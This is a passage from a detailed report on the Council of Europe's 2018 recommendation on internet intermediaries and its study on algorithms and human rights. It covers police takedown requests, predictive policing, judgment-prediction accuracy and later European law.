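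Under the recommendation, companies should collect only the personal data they need for a clear purpose, and let people use a service without having their data combined across devices or services. They should disclose data to others only if the law requires it, or if a court or independent authority has found the disclosure lawful, necessary and proportionate. Complaint procedures should be affordable and lead to an impartial review. Terms of service should not force users to sue in a foreign country or accept binding arbitration.

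### A police officer's request

Suppose a police officer emails a platform and asks it to delete a post that mocks the local police chief. The post is offensive but lawful.

The officer should not have sent the email. It was an attempt to restrict expression without a legal basis, and any hint of trouble for the platform if it refused would also be pressure through non-legal means. Neither exception applies, because the post is not illegal and there is no emergency. An official notice would not be appropriate either, because an authority should send one only after concluding that the content is illegal. If the police believe they have a case, they should ask for an order from a court or independent authority, which should refuse. If such a request leads to a removal, the state should include it in its published figures on content restrictions.

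If an officer asks a platform to remove a post, the platform should check the post against its own published rules, as it would for any other complaint. If the post complies, it should stay up. If the officer also asks for the author's name, the platform should not provide it without a legal requirement or a proper order. In his February draft, Kettemann asked companies to protect users against government requests that conflicted with international standards, and to challenge orders against posts that complied with their own rules. The adopted text has no such instruction, so the platform has to infer from its general duty to respect human rights that it should refuse.

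The case is more difficult when a platform's own rules prohibit insults, because it may then delete the post under those rules and give the police officer a removal that no court would have ordered. The platform should tell the user what it removed and on what basis, and count the police request in its transparency report. But it need not tell the user if doing so would interfere with an ongoing investigation. The delegates, not the experts, added this exception to the guideline on notices from companies.

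The user should either complain to the platform and ask for the post back or go straight to court. They can also bring a claim against the state for the officer's interference, and take it to the European Court of Human Rights if the national courts reject it. That claim depends on evidence that the officer intervened, and a notice that mentions only the platform's rule on insults would conceal the intervention.

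### The recommendation and Turk's public positions

Much of the recommendation matches what Turk had said in public. In Brussels in June 2016, three months before the first draft, she defended limited liability and objected to making portals police their users. The recommendation supports both positions and is compatible with her suggestion that a company might know of illegal content without receiving a notice. Its provisions on remedies fit her answer in Geneva that complaints should start with an explanation and end with access to a court.

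In other respects, the recommendation sets out more duties for companies than Turk seemed comfortable with. She had objected to making platforms responsible for society's "core values", but under the recommendation the most influential ones should take precautions against abusive language and hatred. Companies should also assess their effects on human rights and report serious crimes they learn of from content they have removed. States should encourage self-regulation or co-regulation, which Turk had been wary of in Tallinn. The delegates also added a sentence on disinformation campaigns to the preamble, although Turk had warned against writing standards in response to the alarm about fake news.

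The clearest difference is on delegation. On 18 December 2017, ten days after the CDMSI meeting ended, Turk said in Geneva that states could not go on leaving companies to assess legality. The provision against this had been removed from the draft at least three months earlier. She evidently still held the view, but it is impossible to tell whether she had argued for keeping the provision.

The similarities do not show that Turk wrote or proposed anything in the text. The EU's e-Commerce Directive had contained limited liability and the ban on general monitoring since 2000, and at least one other member, Dirk Voorhoof, had also supported Delfi. The text could also have influenced what Turk said in Geneva, since she had worked on it for almost two years by then.

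### Reception and later use

EDRi welcomed the recommendation, calling it "not perfect" but "a step in the right direction", and singled out the opening guideline on legality and non-legal pressure (New, 2018, *Council Of Europe Adopts Guidelines On Role Of Internet Intermediaries*). In the adoption notice on its *internet intermediaries* page, EDRi predicted "a global impact". Its director, Joe McNamee, had taken part in three of MSI-NET's four meetings, so EDRi was not a detached observer.

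CISAC, a confederation of more than 239 authors' societies, had commented on the draft in August 2017 in its *Comments presented by the International Confederation of Societies of Authors and Composers* (2017). Creators had a lot at stake, because much of the burden of limited liability falls on a songwriter who has to report every pirated copy separately. The final preamble mentions intellectual property, but the guidelines give creators no special procedure. Kettemann's February draft had suggested different notice procedures for copyright, defamation and hate speech.

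The EU later gave creators much more in its 2019 copyright directive, which makes large content-sharing platforms liable for unlicensed works unless they make best efforts to obtain a licence and to keep out works that rights holders have identified. Keeping works out is hard without scanning uploads, although the directive formally rules out general monitoring. A 2021 regulation requires hosts to remove terrorist content within one hour of an order, which can come from a police authority. Because of the delegates' amendment, governments could defend this under the recommendation's exception for urgent cases. The Digital Services Act is closer to the recommendation on explanations and complaints, but it allows removal orders from administrative authorities that need not be independent. The *Russmedia* judgment of December 2025 moved further from the recommendation by requiring a marketplace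 to check some advertisements before publication.

The Council of Europe has continued to build on CM/Rec(2018)2. Its *Internet Intermediaries* page lists the recommendation alongside a guidance note on content moderation and two later drafts, on digital technologies and on hate speech. The Committee of Ministers adopted recommendations on both subjects in 2022, and Turk sat on the committee that drafted the one on digital technologies. In the 2018 recommendation, the Committee of Ministers had also asked states to consider laws against abusive lawsuits meant to silence critics. In 2024 it adopted a recommendation devoted to such lawsuits, which a committee chaired by Turk prepared.

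In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Google LLC and Others v. Russia* that Russia had violated Google's freedom of expression by fining it heavily for not removing political content from YouTube. The ruling is consistent with the recommendation's warning about disproportionate sanctions, but both are based on Article 10, so the similarity alone does not show that the judges were following the committee's text.

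## The study on algorithms and human rights

MSI-NET's second text, the Council of Europe's *Algorithms and Human Rights* (2018), reviews law and academic literature and presents no new data. It identifies the rights that can be affected by "automated data processing", a term that covers processing by algorithms, including decisions that algorithms make or prepare. It then covers what governments could do. According to a notice at the front, the authors, not the Council of Europe, are responsible for the opinions expressed.

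Delft University of Technology's library record for Wagner, Schulz and colleagues' *Algorithms and Human Rights* (2018) lists all thirteen committee members as authors, including Turk and the rapporteur, Ben Wagner. This credit does not show that Turk wrote any of the study.

### How the committee wrote it

The members discussed Wagner's first version in September 2016. According to the Council of Europe's minutes, they found it hard to define algorithms while the technology was changing so fast, and they discussed his case studies at length to identify the rights at stake. By March 2017 Wagner had reorganised the text around specific rights. The members approved and asked for more examples. The Council of Europe recorded that they also wanted the study to mention possible positive effects.

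The February draft, the Council of Europe's *Study on the human rights dimensions of algorithms* (2017), included the questions of whether bias was "more likely" in an automated system and how much bias was acceptable. The published version includes the question of whether bias is more or less likely, but omits the one about acceptable bias. The change fits the decision to include positive effects, though it does not appear in the minutes.

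Turk also reported on the study's progress when she presented the draft recommendation to the CDMSI in June 2017, but what she said about the study is unknown. In September the experts discussed the last two chapters, which Wagner had submitted only at the end of August. The Council of Europe's minutes show that they agreed to end with "concrete proposals for action by member states" and to suggest work on future standards. The published study departs somewhat from their decision in March not to lay down norms, since most of its conclusions state what public bodies "should" do.

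### Decisions, not code

The experts took their definition of an algorithm from the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie: an encoded procedure that turns input data into a desired output through specified calculations. A recipe could almost qualify, so they limited the study to digital algorithms that affect the public at large. They then picked out four features that matter for human rights:

- **Automation.** Software replaces human decision-makers, usually because it can handle more cases faster and people expect it to make fewer errors.
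- **Data analysis.** Software finds correlations in large data sets without establishing what causes them. Bias can sit in the data, where an inspection of the algorithm alone will not find it.
- **Adaptability.** Machine-learning systems derive new rules from data, so even their operators may be unable to predict the results.
- **The social setting.** People choose the training data, decide how to treat false alarms and often trust the output because it looks neutral.

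The fourth feature leads to the study's main claim, that people should scrutinise the decision-making processes around algorithms and not "the algorithms themselves". For example, a score that predicts who will miss a court date does little harm if the court uses it to send reminders, but a lot if a judge uses it to refuse bail. The claim goes too far, though, if it discourages anyone from testing the software. A model can make more errors for one group than another wherever it is used, and the experts recommended audits.

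The experts also doubted that having a person formally take a decision makes much difference, since that person may "rubber stamp" what the software has prepared, for lack of time, context or skill. They concluded that nobody could give proper reasons for the decision, whether or not a person formally took it. That is too sweeping, because a reviewer with the file and an hour to read it can give reasons. But their underlying point has held up well. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, even when the lender formally decides.

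### Police, courts and the 79% figure

The chapter on rights begins with the right to a fair trial, which Article 6 of the Convention protects. Some police forces use software to predict where crimes will happen or who will commit them. The software is trained on police records, which partly reflect where officers have patrolled and whom they have stopped. If the software sends officers back to the same streets, they record more crime there, which makes the next prediction look better founded than it is. Officers may also fail to recognise a prejudice when it appears in a computer's output.

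On scores that predict reoffending, the experts relied on an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found a program used in the United States to be biased against Black people. They cited it in a passage about parole, but the people ProPublica studied were scored after arrest in a Florida county. Among those who did not go on to reoffend, the program had rated about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, against 23% of white defendants. The company that made the program replied that Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. Both findings can be true. Researchers later proved that an imperfect score generally cannot meet both standards of fairness if the two groups have different rates of recorded reoffending. The study does not discuss the resulting need to choose between the standards.

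The experts also considered software that predicts judgments. They called its reliability "relatively low at 79%" and thought it premature to imagine such systems replacing judges. The figure comes from *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016), which called it "strong".

Aletras and colleagues took 584 judgments on torture, fair trial and private life, in half of which the Court had found a violation. They removed the outcome from each text, counted common words and phrases, and grouped related ones into topics. They trained a standard classifier on nine-tenths of the cases, used it to predict the results in the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every case had been tested. The best combination, which used the topics and the Court's account of the circumstances, averaged 79% accuracy, compared with 50% for random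 guessing.

The weak point is the account of the facts. The Court writes it as part of the judgment, so its choice of facts may already reflect the outcome. Aletras and colleagues acknowledged this and called the text a "crude" proxy for the applications and briefs they could not obtain. Their sample also left out applications that the Court rejects without a published judgment. In 2015 there were more than 80,000 of these, compared with 891 judgments on the merits.

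Later research confirmed the problem. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, reviewed 171 papers and found only 12 that used suitable data, meaning data available before the court decided. They cite an experiment on Strasbourg cases in which the best model had an F1 score of 0.92 on facts taken from final judgments and 0.64 on facts the Court had published earlier. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) MSI-NET's experts were right to be cautious, but for the wrong reason. They treated 79% as a forecasting accuracy that was not yet high enough. The experiment had not tested forecasting, so even a score of 99% on the same material would not have justified replacing a judge.

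### Privacy, expression and elections

The experts' main privacy concern was data that people never knowingly provide. Someone may share two harmless facts, which a company combines with a large data set to infer a third, such as a health risk. Consent to sharing those facts means little, because the person could not have foreseen the inference. The experts also cited research from Berkeley which found that as more people deleted their cookies, companies turned to tracking methods users could not see, such as identifying a device by its settings.

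The section on expression covers ranking as well as removal. A post on the tenth page of search results is still online, but hardly anyone will read it. The experts repeated the common worry that personalised feeds trap people in "filter bubbles", but conceded that the European evidence was mixed and that most people use several sources of news.

The study's main objection to automated removal was that governments were encouraging it without a clear legal basis. In its first year, a Europol unit assessed some 11,000 messages across 31 platforms, reportedly leading to the removal of 91.4% of the content. The unit also dealt with material that broke only a platform's own rules, so the percentage shows how often platforms complied, not how much of the content was illegal.

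The study misstates the law at one point. Citing the Hungarian case about Index.hu, the experts wrote that the European Court of Human Rights regards "any obligation" to filter or remove certain types of user comments as excessive. But that judgment concerned comments that were not clearly unlawful, and it left in place the stricter rule on hate speech from *Delfi*. The error favours the position Turk had argued in court, but no evidence links the sentence to her.

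The evidence on elections is also weaker than some of the study's language. The experts warned of a shift that "could jeopardise democracy itself" and cited a Facebook experiment during the American elections of 2010. Researchers showed some users which of their friends had voted, and estimated that this added about 340,000 votes, mostly by influencing those users' friends. The experts wrongly suggested in the main text that users learned how their friends had voted. The experiment measured turnout, not support for a party, though a platform could help one side by showing the message only to that side's likely voters. The experts also quoted another Council of Europe committee, which thought the deeper problem was that regulation could not limit the role of money in campaigns.

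### Discrimination, work and benefits

A program can discriminate without any data on race or sex. If a postcode predicts ethnicity in nine cases out of ten, a rule based on postcodes will have nearly the same effect as one based on ethnicity. The experts thought that algorithms might be better than people at avoiding direct discrimination, since software doesn't need to know what an applicant looks like. They were more worried about indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral factor puts one group at a disadvantage without justification. In their example, a bail program counts previous re-arrests. If police prejudice leads to more re-arrests of one ethnic group, the program gives members of that group higher risk scores, and the judge sees only the scores.

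The study suggested that people should be able to see an "unbiased" version of their search results. Every ranking favours something, so none is unbiased, but search results can be ranked without personal profiling. The EU's Digital Services Act now requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer a version of their recommendations that doesn't use profiling.

Employers were using software to help hire, rate and dismiss people, sometimes on the basis of customer reviews that employees could not easily contest. As an example from public services, the experts cited Poland, where job centres used an automated profile to decide what help an unemployed person could get. The rules were not transparent, and errors could lead to arbitrary decisions. Poland later abandoned the system. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped a Dutch programme for detecting benefit fraud because the law behind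 it violated Article 8 of the Convention, but the experts had no comparable judgment to draw on when they wrote the study.

### A moderator approves a deletion

Suppose a user posts a clip from an extremist's speech with a sarcastic caption attacking it. The platform's software recognises the clip and flags the post for deletion. A moderator who has only a few seconds to decide and does not speak the language of the caption approves the deletion.

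The deletion affects the user's freedom of expression under Article 10 and other people's freedom to receive the post. It may also be discriminatory if the software flags one ethnic group's dialect more often. If the platform used the user's past activity to calculate the score, the user's privacy is affected too. The state must protect these rights even against a private platform. Under Article 13, it must also provide an effective remedy to anyone with an arguable claim that one of these rights has been violated.

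The user's appeal can fail in several ways. Software may answer it, or a second moderator may see the same score and make the same mistake. Neither has a reasoned decision to review, because the first moderator only clicked a button. The user was told only that the post broke the rules on extremism, and so does not know whether to explain the caption or dispute the identification of the clip. A court could examine the case properly, but few people will sue over one post.

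The experts accepted automation for the first stage of a complaint, provided that the user could then go to a higher internal review and finally to a court. They contrasted ordinary users with a member of the European Parliament who complained when YouTube took down her video of a debate on torture. She had it back within hours, with an apology from Google. The Digital Services Act now requires qualified staff to supervise complaint procedures and bars platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means, but this helps only if the staff have time to read the context, such as a video's caption.

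### Transparency, accountability and what states should do

The fourth chapter starts with algorithms that governments already regulated. Makers of slot machines in Australia and New Zealand must submit their software for approval before customers can use it, under a standard that limits how widely a game's results may vary. The experts doubted that this would work elsewhere because a slot machine, unlike a social media feed, has one purpose and a measurable idea of fairness. They also thought regulators lacked the expertise to write good rules, so they advised restraint and put transparency and accountability first.

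The experts preferred "effective transparency" to the publication of source code. It could include the variables a system uses, the goal it is optimised for, its training data and average results. Companies protect source code as a trade secret, people could use it to manipulate the system, and Google was changing its search algorithm hundreds of times a year. Even the full code of a machine learning system may not explain a result. The experts also mentioned zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that could let a company prove that its software follows a rule without revealing the software.

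Later case law supports this approach. The study cites a 2014 German ruling that let a credit agency keep its scoring formula secret. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that a person subject to an automated credit decision is entitled to an intelligible explanation of how their data affected it, and that a formula alone is not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or data protection authority must weigh the competing interests.

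Accountability is harder because control is divided. A developer may not know how a customer will use a program, and the customer may not understand how it works. The experts asked whether product liability should cover software but did not answer. An EU directive has since extended it to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The experts said more firmly that greater efficiency cannot excuse a violation of rights, and suspected that some companies talked about "ethics" to avoid strict regulation.

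The second of the nine conclusions is the most demanding for governments. Under it, public bodies should be accountable for decisions they base on algorithms, and should assess an algorithm's effects on human rights before using it in any area of administration. People harmed by such decisions should also have a means of redress. The sixth conclusion, the closest to a prohibition, repeats the recommendation's rule against general monitoring obligations and applies it to automated tools. The others call for certification and audits, guidelines from sector regulators, closer monitoring during elections, research, public education and new institutions to examine automated decisions.

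The experts did not specify who should carry out an impact assessment, whether the public could read it, or what should happen if it found a serious risk. They wrote that automation must not take place in key areas where it is inappropriate, but did not name any. The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some specific uses, such as predicting from a person's profile or personality alone that they will commit a crime.

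The study's advice to hold back on regulation is its most dated part. Its statement that algorithms cannot detect irony is also out of date, because language models now often can, although a moderation system may still miss it. The study predates systems that write text or act on a user's behalf, and it considers automated persuasion mainly by social media bots.

### Later texts, and Turk's silence on algorithms

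The Council of Europe quickly took up the suggestion of further standards. MSI-AUT finalised a draft on 4 November 2019, according to Access Now's *Algorithmic accountability*, and the Committee of Ministers adopted it as CM/Rec(2020)1 on 8 April 2020. The recommendation no longer advised waiting, and ITPro's *Council of Europe urges a "precautionary" approach to algorithmic systems* reported that the ministers wanted governments to adopt legislation so that the systems they used did not violate human rights. MSI-DIG, with Turk as a member, later produced CM/Rec(2022)13, which returns to freedom of expression and covers transparency, redress and independent research.

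Unlike these recommendations, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence will bind the states that ratify it. Thomas Schneider, who had served on MSI-NET, chaired the committee that negotiated it, and the Committee of Ministers adopted it in May 2024. The treaty covers public authorities and companies acting for them. Each party has some choice over how to address risks from other companies, so the treaty's effect on platforms may vary by country.

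According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, the treaty needs five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members, and takes effect at least three months later. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026) but does not count towards the three because it is not a member of the organisation. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June, according to the Council of Europe. The treaty was not yet in force then, and even a fifth ratification later that month would have brought it into force only on 1 October. It is unclear whether enough states have ratified it since.

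A brief search found no statement by Turk about algorithms in a Council of Europe setting. A 2022 conference biography of Turk, a partner at TRINITI, credits her with expertise in regulating artificial intelligence, and she co-wrote the 2019 article on robots and civil law, but neither gives her view of the study. Her closest remark was in Nicosia in April 2017, when she objected that finding all unlawful content would require total surveillance. She was talking about the liability of intermediaries, but the study's sixth conclusion rests on a similar objection.
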